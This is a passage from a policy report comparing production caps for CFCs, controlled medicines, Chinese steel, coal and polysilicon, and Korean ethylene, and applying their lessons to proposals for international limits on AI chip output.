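| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at baseline | Mid-1989 | Mid-1999 |
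| Deep cuts | 75% from 1994 | 50% from 2005, 85% from 2007 |
| End of production | 1996 | 2010 |

The developed countries' baseline year was already over when they signed the Montreal Protocol, so their firms could not raise CFC output to earn a larger allowance. The developing countries' baseline was still years away, so they could expand first, and China's production grew quickly. The protocol exempted small amounts for uses such as asthma inhalers.

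The treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Members stopped importing CFCs from them in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports from these countries of goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out could still make the chemicals but would lose its best markets for both the chemicals and the appliances. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances, joined in 1992. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty, whereas neither the steel quotas nor the memory chip controls ever bound all the major producers.

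### Paying China and India to close plants

China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol until rich countries offered money. In 1990 governments set up what became the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if the two countries signed. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The large payments for closing plants came later, in 1999, when the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production by 2010. China was then making roughly 45,000 tonnes a year and India about 22,600, so the fund paid around $3,300 per tonne of annual output in China and $3,600 in India. It paid in annual instalments, each tied to a lower production limit for that year. The World Bank, which managed both programmes, sent auditors to verify each plant's output by comparing production logs with stocks and with the amounts used of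 the two main ingredients, carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride. European inspectors had checked steel mills' electricity bills for the same reason. Owners had to dismantle closed plants so that nobody could restart them.

Both countries finished early. China closed its last ordinary CFC plants in mid-2007 and India stopped in August 2008.

### Why the producers went along

DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only a few percent of its sales. In 1986 the American industry's lobby backed international limits because it feared that the United States would otherwise regulate alone and leave European competitors free to sell. In March 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

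The company could also sell substitutes for CFCs. The main ones, HCFCs and HFCs, cost more, so they had little market while CFCs stayed cheap. A cap created that market, and existing CFC makers were best placed to supply it. They could also earn a scarcity rent on their remaining CFC output, though the US Congress took part of that gain by taxing CFCs from 1990. The change cost customers some money, but they could still buy refrigerators.

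Some demand for CFCs continued after the legal supply ended. Owners of older cars needed CFC-12 to refill their air conditioners, and in the mid-1990s smugglers brought large quantities into the United States, often labelled as recycled gas. Much of it came from Russia, which had missed its 1996 deadline, and from developing countries that could still produce it legally. Donor governments later paid Russia to close its plants as well. Demand shrank as owners scrapped the older cars.

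### The CFC-11 violation

CFC-11 was mainly used to blow insulating foam, and by 2010 all reported production had stopped. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, so scientists expected its atmospheric concentration to fall at a steady or quickening pace. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, the gas arrived with other pollutants from eastern Asia.

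World emissions of CFC-11 had risen by 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes a year, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. To find the source, Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used frequent measurements from island stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are often downwind of China. The scientists then used weather data to simulate where each plume of polluted air had come from, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Eastern China was emitting 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12.

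Most of the increase came from in or around the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. The team found no increase in Japan, the Korean peninsula or any other country its stations could observe. But on the central estimate, between 4,000 and 10,000 tonnes of the global increase remained unexplained. The monitoring network had gaps (The Conversation, 2019), so other producers may have gone unnoticed.

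Leaks from old foam could not plausibly have risen so fast, so someone was making CFC-11 again. Since most of it stays in the foam at first, production must have been far larger than emissions. The protocol's technical panel estimated production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, about as much as all the CFC production that the Multilateral Fund had paid China to close. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11. It was cheaper than the permitted HCFC, which China had also begun to restrict in 2013.

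China inspected foam makers across the country and monitored producers of carbon tetrachloride more closely. It had already closed some illegal plants over the preceding years, according to The Conversation. By 2019 CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, roughly 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–17 level and also below the 7,200 tonnes of 2008–12. Enforcement probably explains much of the drop, but emissions of carbon tetrachloride fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that CFC-11 production was already declining in 2017 or early 2018, around the time of the first public report or before it.

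The World Bank's auditors were right about the plants they checked, but the new CFCs came from undeclared sites. Scientists found the violation by measuring the air, which required no one's cooperation, but it took them more than five years.

### US quotas on controlled medicines

The United States caps the production of medicines, such as opioids and amphetamines, that are easy to abuse. Each year the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) decides how many grams of each drug the country may make, based on its estimates of medical and research needs, exports and stocks. It divides the total among licensed manufacturers. Separate quotas limit how much of the ingredient each tablet maker may buy. A firm that exceeds its quota or cannot account for its stock can lose its licence.

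Licensed firms mostly stay within these limits, but the limits have followed demand. The DEA more than quadrupled the national oxycodone quota between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths were rising, and then cut it by more than half over the next decade. An agency that bases a cap on estimated need will tend to raise it when prescriptions go up.

Dividing the total among firms can also cause shortages, even when the total is large enough. In October 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared a shortage of Adderall, an amphetamine for attention deficit disorder. The FDA and DEA said the next year that manufacturers had sold only about 70% of their amphetamine quota in 2022, which left room for about a billion more doses. Some firms had unused quota, while others that wanted to make more had to apply for more. In 2018, production problems at Pfizer similarly left hospitals short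 of injectable opioids, and the DEA had to reassign part of the company's quota to competitors.

Congress's audit office found in 2015 that the agency had also missed its own deadlines for setting quotas in every year from 2001 to 2014.

### When a cap holds against demand

Detecting violations does not seem to be enough to enforce a cap. In the oil, drug and CFC cases, caps held only where a government could and would close a producer that broke them. Everyone in OPEC knows roughly how much oil Kazakhstan pumps, but Kazakhstan keeps exceeding its cap. The DEA faces buyers at least as eager as oil refiners, but its caps hold at the factory because it can shut a firm down. The CFC treaty had no such authority over China, but China's government could shut down the foam makers and had good reasons to do so once the evidence was public.

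Substitutes matter for a different reason, because they affect how long that government must keep enforcing the cap. CFC producers and their customers moved to other chemicals, so the treaty's limits had to hold against strong demand for only a few years. The worst violation came in a part of the market where the substitute was more expensive and getting scarcer. Oil importers and patients have not been able to switch in this way. OPEC's cap breaks down when members cheat, and the DEA's when it is pressed to raise the total or when shortages harm patients.

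Whether a cap can spread beyond the countries that want it depends on trade rules and money. The ban on CFC trade with non-members worked because the members were the main buyers, and $232 million was enough to close the plants in China and India because they were small and made a cheap product. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production quotas for AI chips. A similar trade ban could support those quotas, but at present buyers have no ready substitute for the chips, and the plants would cost more to close.

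## China's cuts in steel, coal and polysilicon, and South Korea's in petrochemicals, since 2016

China's government can close a plant that breaks its rules, which OPEC cannot do. Between 2016 and 2018 it closed about 290 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity, far more than the European Community had in 1980, but Chinese mills made more steel in 2018 than in 2016. Two later schemes have relied more on the firms. China's makers of polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar cells, set out to buy and close surplus plants together, and South Korea's government has been bargaining with the country's petrochemical companies since August 2025.

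### From the State Council to the furnace

In 2015 more than half of the 94 mills in the China Iron and Steel Association lost money, 64.5 billion yuan in all, according to a review of the reforms by S&P Global. They kept their furnaces running partly because of debt. If a heavily indebted mill slowed production, its bank might withdraw credit and bankrupt it.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for steel on 4 February 2016 and one for coal the next day. The steel plan banned new capacity and required officials to use environmental, energy, quality and safety rules to force out old plant, according to a summary by Mizuho Bank (2016). Its target was to remove 100 to 150 million tonnes of annual capacity in five years. The coal plan called for closing 500 million tonnes of capacity and consolidating another 500 million, and officials expected the consolidation to close about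 300 million more.

At a State Council (2016) briefing that August, officials said the economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission, or NDRC) and the industry ministry led a committee of 25 government bodies that met almost every week. They said the provinces had signed "responsibility letters" in June naming the companies and individual pieces of equipment to be shut down. Provincial governments were responsible for meeting their totals, and large state-owned firms that report directly to Beijing had their own targets.

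The first year's targets were to cut 45 million tonnes of steel capacity and 250 million tonnes of coal capacity. By the end of July, China had met 47% of the steel target and 38% of the coal target. Progress was uneven, and some companies had scheduled their closures for the last quarter or December. The State Council sent ten inspection teams. After each province had checked itself, the teams visited plants to see whether owners had dismantled the equipment and sealed the mines so that nobody could restart them.

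When a journalist asked why the government was not leaving the cuts to the market, Lian Weiliang, the NDRC's deputy head, replied that companies with debts to settle and workers to resettle might not want to leave the industry. He also said the closures were the main reason steel prices had recovered that year, but his own figures give this little support. Steel consumption had fallen by 1.9% in seven months and output by only 0.5%, so mills had not yet made steel scarcer at home. Prices may have risen because buyers were restocking or expected bigger closures later.

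### A fund for displaced workers

The central government set aside 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, mainly to resettle workers. The finance ministry set each province's basic payment according to the tonnage it had to close, the number of workers affected and the difficulty of the closures, a Xinhua report reprinted by the steelmaker TISCO (2016) said. Provinces that beat their targets earned a bonus. Lian described the principle as giving more money for closing more and for closing early. The ministry held back about a fifth of the money until inspectors had verified the closures, and it could pay less to provinces that fell behind.

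Beijing told local governments to protect "the employees, not their enterprises", as Qi put it in *China's Industrial De-Capacity Campaign (II)* (2017). Qi expected 1.3 million coal workers and 500,000 steel workers to lose their jobs. The central government spent over 30 billion yuan on resettling 726,000 of them in 2016, according to China Daily's *China to relocate 500,000 workers for capacity cut* (2017), and another 22.2 billion on 377,000 in 2017, according to Reuters' *China spends $3.4 billion to resettle steel, coal workers in 2017* (2018). Spending per worker was therefore about 41,000 yuan in the first year and 59,000 in the second. Some of these workers stayed with the same employer, because companies could also claim subsidies for moving staff to other posts.

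European governments in the 1980s spent most of their steel aid on losses, debts and new equipment. China's fund did not pay owners for their plant, so the programme cost the central government little. Owners and their banks had to deal with the debts through mergers, write-offs or bankruptcy.

### The illegal furnaces

The official target did not cover induction furnaces, in which small mills melted scrap to make cheap, low-quality steel for construction. Earlier crackdowns on these furnaces had failed, according to S&P Global Platts. The government set a new deadline of 30 June 2017 for closing them.

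In January 2017 Beijing ordered provinces to list every company that had sold induction-furnace steel, built capacity illegally or restarted closed plant, according to a timeline by S&P Global (2017). The next month Jiangsu province made Hongtai Steel seal ten furnaces, which could make 2 million tonnes a year, and promise never to run them again. By late April the authorities had closed more than 500 mills with a combined capacity of 119 million tonnes, and nine more inspection teams were due to set out in May, according to SMM's *CISA* (2017). The capacity closed eventually reached about 140 million tonnes.

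To stop the furnaces from coming back, NDRC's *关于做好 2019 年重点领域化解过剩产能工作的通知* (2019), a notice on that year's capacity cuts, told officials to watch for them by satellite, including with infrared images that pick up heat, and to monitor electricity use with the two national grid companies. The steel association also ran a platform where anyone could report an illegal mill. European inspectors had used electricity bills to check mills they already knew about. Grid and satellite data can also reveal undeclared mills, whereas the World Bank's auditors could not find undeclared CFC plants in China.

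The crackdown removed almost as much capacity in about six months as the official programme did in three years. It was easier in some ways, because the mills averaged less than 240,000 tonnes a year and their owners had no legal right to operate.

### Why steel output still rose

China's industry ministry announced in February 2018 that the country would meet its target for steel cuts that year instead of in 2020, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Speeds Steel Cuts as Pressures Rise*. By April 2019 the NDRC reported cuts of more than 150 million tonnes of steel capacity and 810 million tonnes of coal capacity, although some provinces and state-owned groups had not yet met their own targets. Steel output still rose, from about 800 million tonnes in 2015 to over 900 million in 2018, and in the first half of 2019 it was 9.9% higher than a year earlier.

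Much of the steel capacity that China closed was already idle. S&P Global Platts counts more than 80 million tonnes of closures in 2016, of which about 30 million had not been in production. Dialogue Earth's *Efforts to cut steel capacity not working* equates a cut of 140 million tonnes with 12% of the 2015 level, which implies capacity of about 1.17 billion tonnes. At that year's utilisation rate of 71.2%, about 340 million tonnes was idle. China could therefore have met its whole target twice over by closing only idle capacity.

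The surviving mills then used more of their capacity, as in the idle furnace example. If capacity had fallen by 150 million tonnes and nobody had built any more, the mills would have had to run at roughly 90% of capacity to match their 2018 output.

Higher prices also made owners less willing to close plants. The DRC (2016), a government think tank, listed rising steel and coal prices among the programme's difficulties in November 2016. Argus' *China meets over 80pc of 2018 steel capacity cut target* (2018) reports that better profits made the last part of the target harder to meet than its size suggested. Mills earned record profits in 2017 and 2018 and spent some of the money on new equipment. In 2019 the NDRC was still ordering checks on every closure since 2016 to catch plants that had restarted.

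Part of the reported increase in output may be production that previously went unreported. Illegal furnaces are unlikely to have reported everything they made, and when they closed, their customers turned to legal mills that did report. If the furnaces had been running at half their capacity, this shift would have added about 70 million tonnes a year to the official figures, a large share of the increase to 2018. It cannot explain the 9.9% jump in early 2019, long after the furnaces closed. S&P Global links that jump partly to looser pollution limits on output.

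### Swapping old furnaces for new

The ban on new capacity had an exception for capacity swaps, in which a company may build a new furnace if it closes old ones of similar capacity. This lets the industry modernise while, in principle, total capacity stays the same or falls.

In practice, total capacity crept up. If a mill scraps two furnaces rated at 1 million tonnes each and builds one rated at 1.6 million, its rated capacity falls by a fifth. But if the old furnaces together made only 1.7 million tonnes and the new one can make 2 million, its actual capacity has risen. Companies could also offset new capacity by scrapping plant that had not run for years.

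S&P Global expected Chinese mills to start up 142 million tonnes of new capacity in 2019 and 2020, and put the national total at 1.17 to 1.2 billion tonnes by the end of 2019. That is about the same as the 2015 figure implied above. The two totals come from different counts and may not be comparable, but they do not show a lasting fall of 150 million tonnes.

The government later made mills scrap more capacity than they built, and in August 2024 it suspended steel capacity swaps. New capacity rules followed in 2026, and Eco-Business's *Can China's new steel capacity rules accelerate its green transition?* suggests they could favour newer, lower-carbon ways of making steel.

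A chip cap that allowed swaps would have the same problem, but worse, because each generation of chipmaking equipment puts more computing power on a wafer than the last. If companies could replace wafer starts one for one, total computing power would grow even while the number of wafers stayed the same.

### How state and private owners fared

Officially, the cuts depended on the type of plant, regardless of who owned it. Lian told the August 2016 briefing that outdated plants had to close, advanced plants were exempt, and the government would persuade a proportion of those in between to close. But state-owned groups tended to have the large modern plants, while private companies owned most of the induction furnaces and many of the smallest coal mines. The central state groups also negotiated their own targets and drew on the workers' fund directly. The NDRC's 2019 notice told officials to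 treat state and private companies alike, which suggests that some had not been doing so.

Private oil refiners got better terms, because they could win quotas to import crude oil by eliminating inefficient refining capacity. Larger refiners therefore bought smaller ones and closed their old units. By 2019 they had removed about 95 million tonnes a year of capacity in exchange for import quotas of up to 116 million. S&P Global found that almost all of the closed capacity had been idle for a long time, so in effect the government had let refiners run their other plants harder in return for closing idle ones.

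### Steel and coal limits in 2026

In 2021 China turned from cutting steel capacity to limiting mills' annual output. The head of the steel association says the industry cut its output by more than 100 million tonnes between 2021 and 2025 (CCTV News, 2026). Output fell by another 3.1% in the first eight months of 2026, to 652 million tonnes.

Unlike the earlier cuts, these are real falls in production, but it is less clear that the limits caused them. Lee (2026) reports in *Chinese steel cuts raise hopes for Korean steelmakers* that in the first half of 2026 output fell by 3% while consumption fell by 3.6%, and stocks at the big mills reached their highest level in three years. A cap that held production below demand would normally reduce stocks.

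The mills are also struggling to limit their own output. On 15 September the association appealed to its members to obey the output controls, condemn overproduction and meet the annual target, and it asked its price monitors to look out for sales below cost, according to Yicai (2026). It urged about 45 mills, including the large state-owned producers Baowu and Ansteel, to match production to orders. The appeal suggests that some mills were not keeping to the limits.

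The Chinese government initially limited coal output by cutting the mines' working year in 2016 by about 50 days, to 276, which would reduce output by roughly 15% if mines dug the same amount each day. It later relaxed the limit (S&P Global, 2017). Prices had risen sharply by then, and China depends on coal for electricity. In its 2019 notice, the government tried to protect supply while still closing mines. It told the main coal provinces not to let mines stop work all at once, and to speed up approvals for large new ones.

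The remaining limit applies to each mine and is based on its approved capacity. In July 2025 the National Energy Administration ordered checks in eight provinces to find mines that had exceeded their limits. Officials can raise a mine's approved capacity when coal runs short, so the limit works more like the DEA's drug quotas than a fixed cap.

### A forum without enforcement

Chinese steel exports rose as demand at home weakened, and other governments wanted to influence how much capacity China kept. In 2016 the G20, a group of the largest economies, set up the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity, which included China.

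Chinese officials never accepted that the surplus was mainly their problem. At the August 2016 briefing, they pointed out that Chinese mills had run at 71.2% of capacity in 2015, compared with 69.7% worldwide, and that China had never exported more than about 13% of its output. In its plan for 2019, the NDRC told officials to take part in the forum and publicise China's record there. When the forum's first mandate ran out that year, China declined to extend it, and most of the other members continued without China.

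Ministers from 28 countries and the European Union met in October 2025. In GFSEC's *Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity Ministerial Statement* (2025), they agreed to share information on subsidies and trade measures, to record where steel was first melted, and to work out the key elements of a "comprehensive framework for joint action" by June 2026. No country accepted a capacity limit or a closure target, and the statement contains no penalties. The ministers blamed excess capacity on policies in countries outside the forum.

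Five months later, delegates to an OECD meeting welcomed "accelerated efforts" to write the framework, according to OECD's *Steel market pressures mount as global capacity reaches new high* (2026). The surplus keeps growing. The ministers had expected 721 million tonnes of excess capacity by 2027. OECD's *Steel excess capacity continues to weigh on global markets* (2026) now projects 745 million by 2028, with up to 139 million tonnes of new capacity planned, mostly outside the OECD and often with state support.

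Members can still restrict imports. South Korea is seeking to extend its duties on Chinese steel beams for five years. But the ministers complained that exporters get round such measures or send the steel to countries with lower barriers. Even a complete trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would not affect most of China's production, because China uses most of its own steel.

### The polysilicon makers' buyout

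Polysilicon factories in China expanded so quickly that prices fell below cost. In mid-2025 the large producers began to discuss a joint fund to buy out and close weaker plants. GCL, one of these producers, spoke of spending about 50 billion yuan to remove roughly a third of the industry's capacity. In December the main producers registered a company in Beijing, with capital of 3 billion yuan, to carry out the plan.

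The economics were the same as in the four-firm buyout example, with a joint company to make sure every producer paid its share. Ireland's beef processors had used the same reasoning and met the same objection.

In January 2026 China's competition regulator summoned the producers, their trade association and the new company. It warned them not to agree on capacity, output, sales or prices, and not to divide production or profits by their shares in the company. The warning did not rule out every purchase and closure, but the producers had little reason to pay for closures unless they could be sure the others would hold back afterwards, and the regulator had forbidden them to promise each other that.

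The government then tried other ways to shrink the industry. In July it published compulsory limits on energy use for solar manufacturers, including tougher ones for polysilicon plants, according to *China adopts tougher mandatory energy limits for polysilicon plants* (2026). Such limits can force out inefficient plants without any agreement between rivals. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes the energy rules and a new standard for calculating costs as a way to curb sales below cost and speed up consolidation.

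The cost standard soon became the basis for a price floor. Willis (2026), in *Tongwei, GCL Tech, Daqo among eight polysilicon leaders to sign fair pricing*, reported that eight producers, including Tongwei, GCL and Daqo, pledged in August to act together on pricing. According to Zhang (2026), in *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*, they promised not to sell any solar product, even in a tender, below the cost the standard gives for it. The Japanese chipmakers' price floors also depended on official cost calculations, but the US government could punish cheating with duties, whereas the polysilicon producers have only made a public promise.

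Tongwei has meanwhile received competition clearance to buy all of a rival, Qinghai Lihao, according to *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). The regulator therefore seems willing to let one company buy another, though it would not let all the producers manage the surplus together. A takeover does not itself close any plants, but it leaves one fewer firm to persuade to cut capacity, and the buyer can shut the weaker plants without asking its competitors.

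None of these steps had solved the problem by the autumn. On 11 October, two months after the pledge and nine months after the regulator's warning, the eight producers met behind closed doors in Hangzhou to discuss output cuts and sales below cost, according to *Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply* (2026).

### South Korea's petrochemical bargain

South Korea's surplus is in ethylene, the raw material for many plastics. Companies make it by heating naphtha, an oil product, in plants called crackers. In August 2025 the government and the industry agreed to cut annual capacity by 2.7 to 3.7 million tonnes. The government asked the companies to commit to cuts and put in their own money before it would offer support. European governments had also made their steel aid conditional on closures, but many had begun paying before there were any conditions.

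The companies had to work out the cuts among themselves, site by site. Hong (2026), in *롯데·HD현대는 감축, S-OIL은 증설*, describes their progress as of 23 November 2026. The capacities below are in thousands of tonnes of ethylene a year.

| Site and companies | Planned change | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daesan: HD Hyundai, Lotte | −1,100 | Approved in February; the firms' units merged in September |
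| Yeosu: Yeochun NCC, Lotte, Hanwha, DL | −1,390 | Approved in July; 470 idle since August 2025, no date for the other 920 |
| Yeosu: LG Chem, GS Caltex | None yet | LG Chem aims to submit a plan by the end of the year |
| Ulsan: SK Geo Centric, Korea Petrochemical, S-Oil | None yet | Talks deadlocked |
| Ulsan: S-Oil's new plant | +1,800 | Due to start up in stages from January 2027 |

The two approved plans total 2.49 million tonnes, below the bottom of the target range. They suspend production for three years without requiring anyone to scrap the crackers, so the owners could restart them later, like the equipment that Japan's synthetic-fibre makers mothballed.

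At Daesan the owners are putting in 1.2 trillion won, and the state is arranging at least 2.1 trillion won of support. At Yeosu the owners are putting in 545 billion won to repay Yeochun's debts. *여수 석유화학 1호 구조개편 승인* (Lee Han-eol, 2026) lists what they get in return: 450 billion won of new lending, a pause in repayments on existing loans, 200 billion won of import insurance, lower taxes, duty-free naphtha until the end of 2026, and money to keep and retrain workers. Most of this is credit and tax relief, so it will cost the government less than the announced amount if the companies recover.

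In practice, the government has made companies commit to cuts before it helps them, but it has not waited for output to fall. It approved the Yeosu package in July, and four months later Yeochun had not set a date for stopping the larger of the two crackers it had agreed to suspend. The smaller one had already been idle for almost a year when the plan counted it as a cut.

The restructuring talks slowed after war broke out in the Middle East. Margins on some products improved for a while, which gave companies less reason to hurry, according to Metro Seoul (2026). *Petrochemical overhaul faces renewed urgency as margins slide again* (Lee, 2026) reported that by 1 July margins had fallen back below break-even and the pressure to restructure had returned. If a few months of better margins could weaken the case for cuts in an industry with a chronic surplus, chipmakers with record orders would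 need much stronger pressure to cut output.

The biggest obstacle to the cuts is S-Oil's new plant, which can make more ethylene than all the existing crackers in Ulsan combined. S-Oil argues that a new and efficient plant should not have to cut. SK Geo Centric and Korea Petrochemical refuse to plan cuts that exempt it, because they would be closing their own plants to make room for a competitor. Closing the oldest crackers would lower the industry's costs, but exempting the new plant would reward S-Oil for continuing to build during the surplus.

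The government's figure for national capacity, about 14.7 million tonnes, already included the new plant. Current capacity, without the plant, is about 12.9 million tonnes. Once the plant is running and the approved cuts have taken effect, capacity will be about 12.2 million tonnes, only 5% less than today. S-Oil will turn much of its ethylene into plastic and plans to export some of the plastic, but it has not decided how much it will sell at home.

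Moon Shin-hak, the vice-minister for industry, said when he approved the Yeosu plan that the restructuring could succeed only if every site took part "without free riding". The government needs another 210,000 tonnes of cuts to reach the bottom of its target range. LG Chem and GS Caltex could make those cuts between them, even if the companies in Ulsan never agree to any.

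## Proposals to cap AI chip output and what they would limit

People who favour capping AI chip output want to slow the development of AI, or to stop any state from acquiring enough chips to break an international agreement before others could react. Nobody proposes a cap to rescue chipmakers. Most of the recent plans for restraining AI would track each chip and restrict what its owner can do with it, without limiting output. Two proposals from 2025 go further and would let officials limit how many AI chips the world makes.

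### Why limit the number of chips?

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The run takes longer when fewer chips share the work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. With 1,600 H100s, the larger run would also take a week. A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or wait longer. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour production limits for this reason, and say the delay would give regulators time to introduce safety evaluations and other controls.

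The other reason is that an agreement to slow AI down could fail. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China make such an agreement. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he points out that computing power keeps accumulating while the deal holds. If the deal then collapsed, the two countries could be racing with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before.

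Kokotajlo's remedy is to destroy the data centres built during the deal. Everyone could benefit from the chips until then, but someone would have to destroy them just when the two governments had stopped cooperating. Under a production cap, most of those chips would never be made.

### The annual limit in a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. Their draft treaty would mainly restrict how people use chips. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site that inspectors monitor.

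Under Article VI, which covers production, officials would track each AI chip from the making of its memory and logic dies, through packaging, to its installation at a declared site. A plant they could not track would have to stop making AI chips until they could track it.

Members could normally sell chips to each other, but selling chipmaking equipment would need unanimous consent from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. The draft is stricter about equipment because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that built fabs and then left the treaty could keep making chips. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor equipment, much as the Montreal Protocol cut non-members off from trade in CFCs.

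One paragraph of the proposed treaty would let the council "impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", to stop any member from building up the means for a rapid breakout. The limit should leave room for replacing ageing chips and for modest expansion in approved uses. The paragraph gives no figure and no rule for dividing the total among countries or firms. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block a limit. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would not initially have a vote. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept the rules without signing the treaty, as it already accepts nuclear inspections.

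The draft's preferred plan is to let AI chip production continue under monitoring, with a ban on all new AI chips as the fallback if tracking proves impossible. A ban would leave fewer chips for smugglers to divert, but the world would lose whatever useful work the chips could have done. Inspectors would also still have to check that fabs were making only other kinds of chip.

To see how much these options differ, suppose output of AI computing power has doubled every year and chips last five years. If this year's output is 16 units, output in the previous four years was 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the total stock is 31.

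| Stock of computing power | Output keeps doubling | Output frozen at 16 | Replacement only | Ban on new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| After 1 year | 62 | 46 | 31 | 30 |
| After 3 years | 248 | 72 | 31 | 24 |
| After 5 years | 992 | 80 | 31 | 0 |

If output were frozen, the stock of chips would still grow to more than two and a half times its present size. Allowing only enough output to replace worn-out chips would require a 94% cut in the first year, from 16 units to 1, because just one unit wears out that year. Even if the council let the stock grow by 10% that year, output would have to fall by about 74%. Japan's shipyards accepted a 61% cut from their peak, after their orders had already collapsed.

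A complete ban would reduce computing power slowly at first. After three years 77% of it would remain, and probably more, because owners who could not buy new chips would keep old ones running longer.

### National quotas and production licences

Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan includes ongoing production limits. Governments would first define a high-performance AI chip by its computing density, memory bandwidth or score on a standard benchmark. Countries would then agree on production quotas and divide them among their own manufacturers, which would need a licence to produce above a set threshold.

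A firm that exceeded its quota or falsified its records could face fines, lose its licence or lose access to public contracts. Governments could also cut it off from essential supplies such as lithography machines and design software. Losing these supplies would hurt a firm far more than the European Commission's fines hurt steelmakers, because fabs have no substitute for ASML's lithography machines.

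The plan lists the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of quota-holders. Under this list, the largest outsider would be China, which has its own AI chip industry. The plan also does not specify how to divide the total. Shares based on past output would give Taiwan nearly everything, while shares based on capacity would reward countries for building more fabs, much as OPEC's quotas rewarded members for adding capacity.

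Governments could also adjust the quotas over time, taking demand into account among other factors. The plan cites the US quotas on controlled medicines as a model, but those quotas rose as prescriptions did, and a chip cap that followed demand in the same way would not slow the growth of chip output.

### Farmers who idled their worst land

Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 as an example of combining payments with penalties. Crop prices had collapsed, and the act paid farmers to take land out of production, with money from a tax on cotton mills, flour mills and other processors. Cotton was already growing when Congress passed the act in May, so that summer farmers ploughed up about 10 million acres, roughly a quarter of what they had planted.

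The harvested area was about 18% smaller than in 1932, but the crop was the same size, about 13 million bales, because the average yield per acre had risen by more than a fifth. Good weather explains some of the increase. But farmers could also choose which fields to give up, and they had a strong incentive to give up the worst ones and put more work and fertiliser into the rest.

A simple example of slippage is a hypothetical cotton farm with 70 good acres that yield 200 pounds each and 30 poor acres that yield 120 pounds each. If the owner idles the poor land, the planted area falls by 30% but output falls by only about 20%. If yields on the good land then rise by 10%, the total drop in output is 12.5%.

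The 1933 cotton programme was voluntary, but in 1934 Congress set a national quota of 10 million bales and taxed cotton above it at half the market price. That year's crop was 9.6 million bales, although drought also reduced it. The Supreme Court struck down the tax on processors in January 1936, Congress soon repealed the cotton quota, and in 1937 farmers picked a record crop of nearly 19 million bales.

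Tobacco growers were subject to acreage limits for much longer. Between the late 1930s and 1964, growers of flue-cured tobacco, the main type used in cigarettes, more than doubled their yield per acre. In 1965 the government began to limit pounds as well as acres.

A limit on wafer starts has the same weakness as a limit on acres. A chipmaker that had to cut wafer starts by 20% would stop its worst production lines first and try to get more good dies from each remaining wafer, so its output would fall by less than 20%. The evidence from the farm programmes therefore supports the quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose only if those quotas limit factory output.

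### The chip industry in late 2026

A chip cap would need to control far fewer firms than the farm programmes did. The seven that matter most are TSMC, Intel and SMIC, which make logic chips; SK Hynix and Micron, which make memory; Samsung, which makes both; and ASML, which makes lithography machines.

Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and they think only two or three plants run the process used for most AI chips. Samsung and Intel also have leading-edge fabs, but few outside customers for them. In 2025, Tesla ordered $16.5 billion worth of chips from Samsung, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, cannot buy EUV machines because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell them to China. It makes its best chips, including Huawei's AI processors, on older machines in more steps, which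 costs more and wastes more dies.

Buyers want more chips than these companies can make. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that AI companies planning to expand consistently named chip manufacturing capacity as the main constraint. It quotes a Broadcom executive saying that TSMC was reaching the limits of its production capacity and would keep expanding it into 2027.

Memory is also in short supply. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold everything it would make in 2026. The high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips takes up about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so the AI boom has also reduced the supply of memory for phones and laptops.

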